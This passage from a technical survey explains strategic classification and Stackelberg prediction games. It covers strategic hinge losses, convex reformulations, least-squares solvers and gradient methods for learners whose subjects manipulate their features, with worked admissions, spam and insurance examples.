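Costs must also be the same for everyone. In the admissions example, suppose half the applicants have a cost of 1 per unit of score and the other half have a cost of 0.5. The first group can raise their scores by 2 points and the second by 4. To make no errors, the college would need a threshold of 7 for the first group and 9 for the second. With a single threshold $t$ between 7 and 9, it rejects some qualified people from the first group and accepts some unqualified people from the second. These errors add up to 10 per cent of all applicants for any $t$ in that range, and thresholds outside it do worse. A threshold of 5 on true scores would make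 no errors, so in this case manipulation does reduce the best accuracy the college can achieve.

The third requirement, which Shrivastava and colleagues state as an assumption, is that everyone can raise any feature as far as they would be willing to for acceptance. A maximum test score can break this assumption. If the college wanted to admit only people who start at 9 or above, it would need a threshold of 11 on a test that stops at 10. A threshold of 10 lets in everyone above 8, which gives a 10 per cent error rate. Rejecting everybody gives the same rate, and no threshold does better.

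Finally, the boundary has to be straight. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld study curved boundaries under plain distance, where everyone within 2 units of an accepted point gets in. Suppose the qualified people are those inside a circle of radius 1. Even if the learner accepts only the centre, everyone within a circle of radius 2 gets in, an area four times as large. They prove that, after agents respond, the boundary can never curve around an accepted region more tightly than a circle of radius 2. A neural network can fit almost any boundary on fixed data, but once agents respond, some boundaries are impossible under any published rule.

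### A hinge loss that accounts for movement

Finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, so learners usually minimise a surrogate loss. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\max\{0, 1 - y\,h(x)\}$, where $h(x)$ is the score. It penalises wrong decisions and correct ones whose score is within 1 of zero, which favours rules that separate the two classes by a wide margin.

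Adapting the hinge loss by computing it on the features that agents present misleads the learner, as Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) explain in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. Agents move only as far as they need to, so everyone who moves lands exactly on the boundary, with a score of 0 and a loss of 1, regardless of where they started. If the data are separable after agents respond, every rule that makes anyone move has a margin of zero, so the learner can't use the margin to choose between such rules.

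Levanon and Rosenfeld go back to what a margin measures, which is the distance from a point to the nearest point that would receive a different decision. In their strategic version, the decision is the one a person receives after responding, but the distance is still between true features. For a linear rule and plain distance, the final decision changes where $w \cdot x + b = -2\|w\|$. Measuring the margin from there gives the strategic hinge loss:

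$$\ell(w, b) = \max\{0,\; 1 - y\,(w \cdot x + b + 2\|w\|)\}$$

The formula no longer contains the inner problem. If the final decision is wrong, the loss is at least 1, so the average strategic hinge loss is never below the strategic risk.

The table compares the two losses when $w$ has length 1.

| True score | Presented score | Qualified: hinge on presented features | Qualified: strategic hinge | Unqualified: hinge on presented features | Unqualified: strategic hinge |
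|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | -3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| -1.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| -0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

An unqualified person who starts at -1.9 only just gets in, and a slightly stricter rule would keep them out. One who starts at -0.1 gets in easily. The ordinary hinge loss is 1 for both, but the strategic hinge loss is much higher for the one who starts at -0.1.

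In Levanon and Rosenfeld's experiments on simulated data, training with either the strategic hinge or the ordinary hinge on presented features reached roughly the best possible accuracy on easy problems when the learner had the full training set, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples. On a harder problem, the ordinary hinge never reached the best accuracy, and overfitting was not the cause. Their bound on the strategic risk left out a term, which Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld supply. With that term included, the bound on the gap between the risk and the training loss still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples.

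The strategic hinge loss isn't convex, because for qualified people the term $-2\|w\|$ bends it downwards. With a single feature, no intercept and a qualified person at $x = 0$, the loss is $\max\{0, 1 - 2|w|\}$. It is 0 at $w = -\tfrac12$ and at $w = \tfrac12$, but 1 halfway between them. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld restore convexity by adding a penalty of $2\lambda\|w\|$, where $\lambda$ is at least the share of qualified people. It works because

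$$\max\{0,\; 1 - w \cdot x - b - 2\|w\|\} + 2\|w\| = \max\{2\|w\|,\; 1 - w \cdot x - b\}$$

and the right-hand side is convex.

In the standard setting, if all agents have the same known cost and the intercept is free, the learner can simplify the problem by defining $b' = b + 2\|w\|$. The strategic hinge loss then becomes the ordinary hinge loss on true features, which is convex in $w$ and $b'$. So the learner can train an ordinary support vector machine on true features and subtract $2\|w\|$ from its intercept. This gives the same rule as minimising the strategic hinge loss, as long as any penalty depends only on $w$.

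Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that the shift result for error counts doesn't imply that a learner can minimise a surrogate on true features and then shift the resulting rule. They say this is why the strategic hinge is needed. Using a surrogate this way may give a rule that makes more errors than necessary, but in this setting the strategic hinge gives the same rule.

The strategic hinge is useful when no single change to the intercept can correct for the agents' shift. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use it to prepare for a set of possible costs, each of which implies a different shift. Levanon and Rosenfeld also consider populations where some agents want to be accepted and others want to be rejected. The term $2\|w\|$ has a positive sign for the first group and a negative sign for the second, so the same change to the intercept can't correct for both.

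### Agents who value the raw score

Dong and colleagues obtain a convex problem in a different way, with their raw-score agents, who move by exactly $w$ if they pay half the squared distance. Leaving out the intercept, as Dong and colleagues do, the agent's score after moving is

$$w \cdot (x + w) = w \cdot x + \|w\|^2$$

For an unqualified agent, the hinge loss is therefore $\max\{0,\, 1 + w \cdot x + \|w\|^2\}$ and the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{\,w \cdot x + \|w\|^2})$. Each is an increasing convex function of $w \cdot x + \|w\|^2$, which is convex in $w$, so both losses are convex. The learner can then minimise them with standard methods, and any local minimum is also a global one.

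Their theorem covers any cost $f(z - x)$ for which $f$ is convex, is positive except at zero, and satisfies $f(av) = a^r f(v)$ for every positive $a$ and some fixed $r > 1$. The proof uses the convex conjugate of $f$, which here is the most that an agent can gain by moving, net of cost:

$$f^*(w) = \max_v\; \{w \cdot v - f(v)\}$$

For each fixed move $v$ the expression in braces is linear in $w$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so $f^*$ is convex. If $f$ is smooth, the best move satisfies $w = \nabla f(v)$. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then gives $w \cdot v = r f(v)$. The net gain is therefore $(r-1)f(v)$, and the rise in the score is $r/(r-1)$ times the net gain. This makes the final score

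$$w \cdot x + \frac{r}{r-1}\, f^*(w)$$

which is convex in $w$. With half the squared distance, $r = 2$ and $f^*(w) = \tfrac12\|w\|^2$, which gives the $\|w\|^2$ above. Dong and colleagues also prove the result for costs that aren't smooth. The requirement that $f$ be positive rules out costs under which agents can change some combination of features for free, since they might then raise their scores without limit.

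The theorem allows agents to have different costs, because each agent's loss is convex under their own cost and a sum of convex losses is convex. In this respect it is more general than the shifted half-space, which requires all agents to have the same cost.

If qualified agents move as well, however, their hinge loss would be $\max\{0,\, 1 - w \cdot x - \|w\|^2\}$, which is not convex in $w$ because of the $-\|w\|^2$ term. With one feature and a qualified agent at $x = 0$, for example, the loss is 0 at $w = \pm 1$ but 1 at $w = 0$. If all agents moved and had the same known cost, a free intercept could absorb $\|w\|^2$, just as it absorbed $2\|w\|$ in the strategic hinge. Dong and colleagues let costs differ and don't assume that the learner knows them, so a single intercept can't do this.

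Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that qualified agents don't move. They argue that a good rule should work without requiring these agents to adapt to it. For example, a spam filter that assumes everyone manipulates may be accurate only if honest senders also rewrite their emails to get past it.

The assumption suits spam better than admissions, where a qualified applicant just below the threshold has good reason to pay for coaching. It also changes the lowest error rate the learner can achieve. Suppose only unqualified applicants moved in the admissions example. A threshold $t$ between 5 and 7 would then wrongly reject the qualified applicants between 5 and $t$ and wrongly accept the unqualified applicants between $t-2$ and 5. Together these groups make up 20 per cent of applicants for every such $t$, and no other threshold gives a lower error rate. If qualified applicants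 move too, a threshold of 7 produces no errors.

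## When can the agents' optimality conditions replace the inner problem?

Even without a formula for the agents' response, the learner may have equations that only the best response satisfies. It can then drop the inner problem, add those equations to its own problem as constraints, and choose the rule and the responses together. Suppose a follower sees $u$ and chooses $v$ to minimise $G(u,v)$, with no limits on $v$. If $G$ is smooth and convex in $v$, then $v$ is a best response exactly when the gradient of $G$ is zero there, so the bi-level program becomes

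$$\min_{u,v}\; F(u,v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla_v G(u,v) = 0$$

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this equation to problems with constraints.

The agents' optimality conditions can replace the inner problem only if that problem is convex. In the admissions example, suppose moving costs half the squared distance, so that people will again move up to 2 points. The yes-or-no payoff is flat on either side of the threshold, and the slope of the cost is zero at a person's true score. Staying put therefore satisfies the first-order condition for almost everyone, including those who would gain by moving. A learner that used this condition as its constraint could assume nobody moves. It would then publish a threshold of 5, expect no errors, and misclassify 20 per cent of applicants.

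### Why limits on features cause trouble

Suppose an applicant values the raw score and maximises $bz - \tfrac12(z-x)^2$, but the test has a maximum score of 10. The KKT conditions are

$$z = x + b - \mu, \qquad \mu \ge 0, \qquad z \le 10, \qquad \mu\,(10 - z) = 0$$

The multiplier $\mu$ measures how strongly the maximum constrains the applicant. The last equation, a complementarity condition, means that the maximum can constrain the applicant only if they have reached it.

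An applicant who starts at 9 presents $9 + b$ when $b$ is below 1, and 10 after that. The response has a kink at $b = 1$, where its slope drops from 1 to 0, so the learner's loss may have a kink there too. The complementarity condition is also non-convex. The pairs $(\mu, 10-z) = (1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both satisfy it, but their midpoint doesn't. Each applicant is either at the maximum or below it, so 20 applicants give more than a million combinations.

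Brückner and Scheffer identify constraints on the follower as the main difficulty in bi-level programs of this kind. The usual remedy in 2011 was to relax the complementarity conditions, but they warn that this worked only for small problems and might not reach even a local optimum. They therefore solve a case where the follower is unconstrained.

### The Stackelberg prediction game

In their spam-filtering game, the provider's filter has weights $w$ and a single sender rewrites all messages. A positive score now means spam, so the sender wants low scores. Message $i$ has original features $x_i$, presented features $z_i$ and label $y_i$. If all $n$ messages have equal weight, the provider minimises

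$$\frac1n \sum_i \ell(w \cdot z_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w\|^2$$

and the sender minimises

$$\frac1n \sum_i \Big[\, g(w \cdot z_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\sigma}{2}\|z_i - x_i\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\ell$ and $g$ are the two sides' losses, $\rho$ penalises large weights, and $\sigma$ sets the cost of rewriting.

If $g$ is convex and smooth in the score, the sender's problem has one solution, at which the gradient is zero:

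$$g'(w \cdot z_i,\, y_i)\, w + \sigma(z_i - x_i) = 0$$

So $z_i = x_i + \tau_i w$ for some number $\tau_i$. Every message moves along $w$, and however many features it has, the learner needs only one unknown to describe its response. Substituting this into both problems gives a single-level program:

$$\min_{w,\,\tau}\; \frac1n \sum_i \ell\big(w \cdot x_i + \tau_i\|w\|^2,\, y_i\big) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau_i = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\, g'\big(w \cdot x_i + \tau_i\|w\|^2,\, y_i\big)$$

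With a linear loss, where $g$ is the score, $\tau_i = -1/\sigma$ for every message, which is the raw-score response from earlier sections in the opposite direction. With the logistic loss, $g = \log(1 + e^{\text{score}})$, messages that already pass easily hardly move. If $\sigma$ and $\|w\|$ are both 1, a message with a score of 0.5 falls to 0, but one with a score of -2.95 falls only to -3.

Sequential quadratic programming can solve this program. At each step it replaces the objective with a quadratic approximation and the constraints with linear ones, solves this simpler problem, and repeats from the new point. Brückner and Scheffer show that such methods can reach a point satisfying the KKT conditions of the whole program if both losses are smooth enough. In their experiments, they used a different solver, Ipopt, for the logistic version. The sender's conditions identify its best response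 exactly because its problem is convex. The whole program isn't convex in $w$ and $\tau$ together, so a point that satisfies its KKT conditions may not be the learner's best rule.

The theorem also requires that the sender be able to reach every point in feature space. In the experiments, each feature is 1 if an email contains a particular word and 0 if it doesn't. The modelled sender can also choose values in between, such as 1/3, which no real email can have.

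### The spam experiments

The four email collections contained between 75,496 and 169,612 messages. From the 4,000 oldest in each, Brückner and Scheffer drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, trained every filter on them, and repeated this 20 times. They tested the filters on all the later messages, in date order. They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags).

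Each collection's test messages were divided into 20 periods, which gave 80 comparisons between any two filters. The table shows the number of statistically significant wins and losses for each game-based filter. The Nash filter comes from the game in which both sides move at once, and the "SVM for invariances" is a support vector machine trained against worst-case changes.

| Opponent | Stackelberg, logistic loss | Stackelberg, linear loss | Nash |
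|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 won, 6 lost | 54 won, 6 lost | 72 won, 0 lost |
| Logistic regression | 57 won, 5 lost | 48 won, 6 lost | 72 won, 0 lost |
| SVM for invariances | 30 won, 18 lost | 23 won, 20 lost | 40 won, 6 lost |
| Nash | 16 won, 14 lost | 17 won, 33 lost | |

Preparing for change clearly helped, but there is little sign that treating the learner as the leader helped more than assuming simultaneous moves. The Nash filter had the best record against the other three opponents and roughly tied with the better Stackelberg filter. The experiment didn't directly test leadership, because it used existing emails whose senders had never seen any of these filters.

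The game-based filters also took much longer to train than the standard ones, and their advantage shrank as the number of training emails grew.

### When both sides use squared loss

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020), in *Optimal learning from verified training data*, found a version of the game that a learner can solve globally. The learner predicts a number, such as an insurance customer's medical costs, and each customer wants a particular prediction. The learner has a verified sample with each person's true features $x$, true value $y$ and wanted value $t$. Once it publishes the weights $w$, an agent solves

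$$\min_z\; (w \cdot z - t)^2 + \gamma\,\|z - x\|^2$$

and the learner wants $w \cdot z$ to be close to $y$. A larger $\gamma$ makes manipulation more expensive. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$z = x - \frac{1}{\gamma}(w \cdot z - t)\, w$$

Let $h = w \cdot x$ be the honest prediction, $p = w \cdot z$ the prediction after manipulation, and $s = \|w\|^2/\gamma$. Multiplying both sides by $w$ gives $p = h - s(p - t)$, and therefore

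$$p = \frac{h + s\,t}{1 + s}$$

The final prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the value the agent wants. If the honest prediction is 1 and the agent wants 3, the final prediction is 2 when $s = 1$ and 2.5 when $s = 3$. Larger model weights give the agent more influence because the same change in features then changes the prediction more.

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and a learner predicts the prices of two houses from one feature. The feature is 1 for the first house and 2 for the second, the houses are worth 1 and 2, and each seller wants a prediction 2 above the true value. The learner's total squared error has two local minima:

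| Weight | Honest predictions | Predictions after manipulation | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.58, 1.16 | 1.19, 1.87 | 0.051 |
| -1.37 | -1.37, -2.74 | 1.48, 1.66 | 0.349 |

At the best weight, the learner deliberately predicts too low and lets the sellers raise the predictions to about the right level. But the error is 5 at a weight of 0, which lies between the two minima. A method that only moves downhill from a weight of -1 ends at -1.37, where the error is almost seven times the lowest possible.

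### From thirty semidefinite programs to one

To find the global minimum, Bishop and colleagues treat $s$ as a separate variable and write the learner's problem as a fraction:

$$\min_{w,\,s}\; \frac{\sum_i \big(w \cdot x_i + s\,t_i - (1+s)\,y_i\big)^2}{(1+s)^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|^2 = \gamma s$$

To test whether an error of $q$ is achievable, the learner minimises $N - qD$ under the same constraint, where $N$ is the numerator and $D$ is the denominator. If the minimum is positive, no rule has an error as low as $q$, and if it is negative, some rule has an error below $q$. The lowest achievable error is the value of $q$ at which the minimum is zero, and the learner can find it by bisection. It starts with the range from 0 to $\sum_i y_i^2$, which is the error of predicting 0 for everyone, and halves the range with each test. In the example with two houses, 30 tests narrow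 a range of 5 to less than a hundred-millionth.

Each test is itself a non-convex problem, but it has a quadratic objective and only one quadratic constraint. The S-lemma applies to such problems. If a quadratic function $k$ takes both positive and negative values, then a quadratic function $f$ is non-negative wherever $k = 0$ if and only if $f + \lambda k$ is non-negative everywhere for some number $\lambda$. A quadratic is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues). Each test therefore becomes a semidefinite program, which maximises a linear function while keeping a matrix positive semidefinite. These programs are convex, so a solver can find their global optimum.

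Bishop and colleagues tested the method on the medical costs of 1,338 people in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020). When the simulated customers wanted a quote $100 too low and $\gamma$ was above 0.4, the method's predictions were on average at least $45 more accurate than those of ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. The advantage was at least $120 when they wanted $300 off and $\gamma$ was above 0.5. The method also beat a local solver applied to Brückner and Scheffer's program, which performed erratically. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers called what they took to be that baseline "suspiciously bad" and asked whether it had been run properly. The simulated customers responded exactly as the method assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with real customers.

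Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed the bisection, which had needed about 30 semidefinite programs in their tests. The lowest achievable error is the largest number $\mu$ for which $N - \mu D$ is non-negative wherever the constraint holds. By the S-lemma, the learner can find it by solving

$$\max_{\mu,\,\lambda}\; \mu \quad \text{subject to} \quad A - \mu B + \lambda C \;\text{ being positive semidefinite}$$

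where the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ represent $N$, $D$ and the constraint. Since $\mu$ enters the matrix linearly, it can be a variable of the program, and one semidefinite program is enough.

They then changed coordinates so that the matrices became almost diagonal. This splits the condition on one large matrix into conditions on many small ones and gives a second-order cone program, a simpler kind of convex problem. With $n$ features, each step of the solver then takes time proportional to $n$ instead of $n^3$. For 1,000 records and 2,000 features, the bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 and the cone program 0.37. The cone program was about 9,700 times faster than the bisection, or about 20,000 times faster without the 0.41 seconds needed to change coordinates.

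### Least squares on a sphere

The change of coordinates is a spectral decomposition, which becomes slow when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it by defining new variables:

$$\tilde w = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+s)}\, w, \qquad \tilde\alpha = \frac{s-1}{s+1}$$

These always satisfy $\|\tilde w\|^2 + \tilde\alpha^2 = 1$, so they lie on a sphere. Zero weights correspond to $\tilde\alpha = -1$, and $\tilde\alpha$ approaches 1 as the weights grow without limit. In these variables, the prediction after manipulation is

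$$p = \frac{t}{2} + \frac{\tilde\alpha}{2}\, t + \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{2}\, \tilde w \cdot x$$

This is linear in $\tilde w$ and $\tilde\alpha$ and no longer contains a fraction, so the learner solves an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere.

A sphere isn't a convex set, and both local minima in the example with two houses survive the change of variables. But there is a simple test for the global one. Let $r$ combine $\tilde w$ and $\tilde\alpha$, and write the squared error as $r^\top H r + 2 g \cdot r$ plus a constant, where $g$ is now a fixed vector. A point $r$ on the sphere is globally optimal exactly when some number $\lambda$ satisfies

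$$(H + \lambda I)\, r = -g \quad \text{and} \quad H + \lambda I \;\text{ is positive semidefinite}$$

These conditions are sufficient because they make $r$ a minimiser, over the whole space, of the squared error plus $\lambda(\|r\|^2 - 1)$. The second condition makes this sum convex, and the first makes its gradient zero at $r$. The added term is zero on the sphere, so $r$ also minimises the squared error there.

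In the example, the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is about 0.033, so the second condition requires $\lambda$ to be at least -0.033. The weight of 0.58 gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.04, which satisfies this condition. The weight of -1.37 satisfies the first condition, but its $\lambda$ of about -0.11 fails the second.

The fastest solver for this version uses the data matrix only to multiply it by vectors, so it can skip the zeros in sparse data. On dense data with 5,000 records and 10,000 features, it took 1.6 seconds, while the cone program took 95 seconds. On sparse data with 15,000 records, 30,000 features and one nonzero entry in 10,000, it took 0.037 seconds, while the cone program took 991 seconds, including 912 seconds for the spectral decomposition.

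These methods let each agent want something different but require the same $\gamma$ for everyone. If $\gamma$ varied, each agent would have their own $s$, and the learner would face a sum of fractions with different denominators. The learner must also know what each person in its sample wants, which Bishop and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible.

### Later work on the sphere version

Li and Liu (2024) examine in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation* whether the method recovers the true weights when the game generates the data. They conclude that its error tends to zero as the sample grows, for normally distributed data with the number of features growing in proportion to the number of records. This is hard to reconcile with the case where manipulation is prohibitively costly and the method reduces to ordinary least squares. In that case, with half as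 many features as records and a noise variance of 1, the distance between the estimated and true weights stays close to 1 however large the sample.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another solver. It keeps two copies of $r$, fits one to the data, rescales the other to length 1, and gradually forces them to agree. The fitting step solves a linear system with the same matrix each time, so the solver needs to factorise it only once.

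They claim that every point satisfying the KKT conditions of the sphere problem is globally optimal, but global optimality also requires $H + \lambda I$ to be positive semidefinite. The weight of -1.37 in the example is a counterexample. If their algorithm starts there with the matching multiplier and a penalty parameter of 1, it stays there. In their tests on real data, however, the algorithm came within 0.01 per cent of the cone program's objective value every time.

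Whether it is faster is also unclear. On very sparse data with 30,000 features, it took 0.68 seconds against the 2022 solver's 1.35 with 15,000 records, but 8.97 seconds against 2.78 with 90,000. For the smaller problem, Wang and colleagues had reported 0.037 seconds on an older computer, far less than either solver took in the 2026 comparison.

### What squared loss gives up in classification

A learner could use these solvers for classification by setting $y$ to +1 or -1, setting $t$ to 1 for everyone who wants to be accepted, and accepting people whose prediction is at least zero. But both the agents' and the learner's aims would then differ from those in strategic classification.

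Agents would want a prediction of exactly 1. With $s = 1$, someone whose unmodified features give a prediction of 3 would change them to lower it to 2, although they were already accepted. Like raw-score agents, these agents would also change their features to improve a prediction that still leaves them rejected, and they would move their features further to be accepted if the weights were larger.

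The learner's squared loss for predicting 3 for a qualified person is $(3-1)^2 = 4$, the same as for predicting -1, which wrongly rejects them. The rule with the lowest squared error may therefore misclassify more people than necessary, even if the solver finds the global minimum and agents behave exactly as the model assumes.

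## How can a learner compute gradients through the agents' response?

Squared loss makes the learner's problem solvable, but it doesn't match what the learner or the agents want. The learner can instead keep a classification loss, accept that the problem isn't convex, and improve the rule by gradient descent, as with neural networks. Each step needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the rule, including the part that comes from agents responding to the rule.

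Levanon and Rosenfeld call the objective strategic empirical risk minimisation. The learner has the true features and labels of $n$ people. It simulates how each of them would respond to the rule $\theta$ and averages a surrogate loss over the features they would present:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(\theta;\, \Delta_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A penalty term can also be added, for example to serve social aims. Computing gradients through the response $\Delta_\theta$ is difficult because the response can jump, as it does when a rising threshold makes an agent give up. The derivative doesn't exist at the jump, and its value just before doesn't indicate that a jump is near.

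### A smoothed response

Levanon and Rosenfeld's solution is to simulate agents with the smooth S-shaped payoff mentioned earlier. For a score $s$ it is:

$$\sigma_\tau(s) = \tfrac12\sqrt{(s/\tau+1)^2+1}\; -\; \tfrac12\sqrt{(s/\tau-1)^2+1}$$

The curve approaches the yes-or-no step as the temperature $\tau$ shrinks. They chose this curve because the first term is convex and the second, with its minus sign, is concave. This lets them use the convex-concave procedure, which finds an agent's response as follows:

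- Start at the agent's true features.
- Replace the convex term with its tangent at the current point. If the cost is convex, the whole payoff is now concave.
- Find the maximum of this concave payoff with a standard solver and move there.
- Repeat until the point stops moving, which in their experiments usually took at most five rounds.

The tangent never lies above the convex term, so no round can lower the smoothed payoff. These rounds make up the forward pass. The backward pass uses a differentiable convex solver on the last concave problem to get the derivatives of the solution with respect to the rule's weights and intercept. These derivatives are approximate even for the smoothed agent, because the tangent matches the convex term's slope at the solution but not its curvature.

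The procedure guarantees only a local maximum, which matters more at low temperatures. Suppose the weights have length 1, moving costs half the squared distance, and an agent starts with a score of -1. A yes-or-no agent would move to a score of 0, at a cost of 0.5. At $\tau=1$ the smoothed agent stops at -0.32, where the rule still rejects them. At $\tau=0.2$ the smoothed payoff is highest at a score of 0.29, but the procedure stops at -0.95 because the curve is almost flat near the starting point.

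Levanon and Rosenfeld trained at $\tau=1$ and simulated their test users at $\tau=0.2$. With the costs and weights used here, the simulated users would be accepted only if they started within 0.71 of the boundary in training and 0.79 in testing, whereas a yes-or-no agent would travel up to 2. Their test users were not exact best responders, but they used different costs and weights, so the size of the effect on their results is unclear.

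The method also needs the score to be linear in the features agents can change, because otherwise the two terms may not be convex and concave. The score can depend on fixed features in any way. A neural network also qualifies if agents' moves and the cost function are defined in the space of its last hidden layer, but this makes sense only if that layer's dimensions correspond to things people can change.

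### What the 2021 experiments found

Levanon and Rosenfeld's main comparison used 7,076 examples from a social network, half of them spam. Ordinary training gave 81 per cent accuracy when users did not change their features in response to the classifier and about 54 per cent when they did. The algorithm by Hardt and colleagues, which assumes a separable cost, reached about 69 per cent when the true cost was nearly separable. Its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance, as a squared-distance term in the cost gained weight. Strategic training reached about 80 per cent when that term had a weight of at least 0.2, but it had the advantage of training with exactly the cost used in the test.

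They also trained recurrent neural networks to predict bankruptcy from the histories of 422 firms, where a firm could alter only its latest figures. Strategic training beat ordinary training by about 15 percentage points. In a test on synthetic data, the learner could change the manipulation cost as well as the rule, much as a bank can change the fees on its credit cards. Learning both gave 97 per cent accuracy, against 72 per cent with the original cost.

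In the manifold test, agents could move only along a curve, $x_2 = -x_1^2$, which the learner didn't know. Strategic training that assumed agents could move in any direction got 52 per cent of decisions right. Ordinary training, which ignored movement, did much better, at 89 per cent. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent when the learner estimated the curve from the data and let each simulated agent move only along the tangent at its starting point.

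### Differentiating an optimality condition

A solver can return derivatives without retracing its steps, because the agent's optimality condition has to keep holding when the rule changes. Let $F(\theta,z)$ be the gradient of the agent's payoff with respect to $z$, so that $F=0$ at the best response. If $\theta$ changes and the agent adjusts, $F$ must stay at zero:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\,\frac{dz}{d\theta} = 0 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{dz}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

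If an agent's response $z$ satisfies $F(z,b)=0$, where $F$ is smooth and the matrix $\partial F/\partial z$ is invertible, the implicit function theorem gives $dz/db = -(\partial F/\partial z)^{-1}\,\partial F/\partial b$. For example, an agent who maximises $bz - \tfrac12(z-x)^2$ has the first-order condition $F = b - (z-x) = 0$, so $\partial F/\partial b = 1$ and $\partial F/\partial z = -1$. The formula then gives $dz/db = 1$, which matches the derivative of the explicit response $z = x+b$.

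The same approach works when agents affect each other. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, study agents who value the raw score but are harmed when others manipulate too, for instance because many inflated applications prompt an audit. Under their assumptions, the agents' joint behaviour is the unique maximum of a single concave function, so the learner can differentiate that function's optimality conditions. They prove that the derivative exists except possibly when a feature is at its upper or lower limit and the multiplier on that limit is zero. The kink at the maximum test score, from the last section, is one such case.

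Beyond the kink, the derivative is correct but not very informative. In *You Shall Pass*, Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023) prove that an exact derivative loses one direction for each independent constraint that binds, and that this can make training stall far from the optimum. They studied models that feed predictions into an optimisation problem, and suggest that bi-level methods probably have the same weakness. As a remedy, they compute the derivative as if the feasible set had a smooth, rounded boundary. If many applicants in the test example were at the maximum score, the learner would get only the direct derivative for them, although a large enough cut in $b$ would make them move.

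### A derivative for non-linear rules

Geary and colleagues apply the theorem to their Lagrangian response, which finds the cheapest accepted point by putting prices $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ on rejection and overspending. Three conditions hold at the solution: the gradient of $L$ with respect to $z$ is zero, $\mu_1(h-\epsilon)=0$, and $\mu_2(c-2)=0$. Differentiating all three gives a linear system, written here with the sign of $\mu_1$ corrected:

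$$\begin{bmatrix} \nabla^2_{zz}L & -\nabla_z h & \nabla_z c \\ \mu_1 \nabla_z h^\top & h-\epsilon & 0 \\ \mu_2 \nabla_z c^\top & 0 & c-2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} dz/d\theta \\ d\mu_1/d\theta \\ d\mu_2/d\theta \end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix} \partial^2 L/\partial\theta\,\partial z \\ \mu_1\, \partial h/\partial\theta \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

We can check this with the earlier agent at $(3,2)$, who moves to $(3.96,3.28)$ when $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and $b=-5$. Here $\mu_1=1.6$ and $\mu_2=0$. Solving the system for a change in $b$ gives $dz/db=-w$. If the learner raises $b$ by 0.1, the boundary moves 0.1 closer to the agent, who can then stop at $(3.90,3.20)$.

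With $p$ features, the matrix has only $p+2$ rows, however many parameters the rule has. The learner needs the product of $\partial\ell/\partial\Delta$ with the derivative of the response, not the whole derivative, so one linear solve per agent is enough. Geary and colleagues approximate the inverse of the matrix, $A$, with the first few terms of a Neumann series:

$$A^{-1} \approx \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (I-\alpha A)^k$$

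This requires only multiplications by $A$, but it converges only if repeated multiplication by $I-\alpha A$ shrinks the vectors involved.

The system has no unique solution where the response jumps. For a linear rule and squared distance, an agent for whom moving is only just worthwhile has $h=\epsilon$ and $c=2$, and the gradients of $h$ and $c$ point the same way. If both Lagrange multipliers are positive, the last two rows of the matrix are then proportional, so it has no inverse. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) describes a common fix for matrices that are hard to invert, which is to add a small multiple of the identity. This makes the calculation possible, but the result isn't the derivative of the response, because the response has no derivative at a jump.

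### Unrolling the agent's search

The learner can instead treat the agent's search as a long formula and differentiate every step of it, which is called unrolling. Suppose the raw-score agent climbs towards their best response by repeating

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + 0.1\,\big(b - (z_k - x)\big)$$

from $z_0=x$. Differentiating each step gives $dz_{k+1}/db = 0.9\,dz_k/db + 0.1$, so the derivative after $k$ steps is $1-0.9^k$. After 10 steps it is 0.65, and it approaches the correct value of 1 as the search continues.

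*Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) compares the computational requirements of several versions. In the table, the rule has $N$ parameters, the agent chooses $M$ features, the search takes $T$ steps, and each step takes time $c$. The table omits constant factors except where checkpointing doubles the time.

| Method | Time | Memory | Exact for the $T$-step search? |
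|---|---|---|---|
| Forward unrolling | $cNT$ | $MN$ | Yes |
| Reverse unrolling | $cT$ | $MT$ | Yes |
| Reverse unrolling with checkpoints | $2cT$ | $M\sqrt{T}$ | Yes |
| Reverse unrolling of the last $K$ steps | $cK$ | $MK$ | No |

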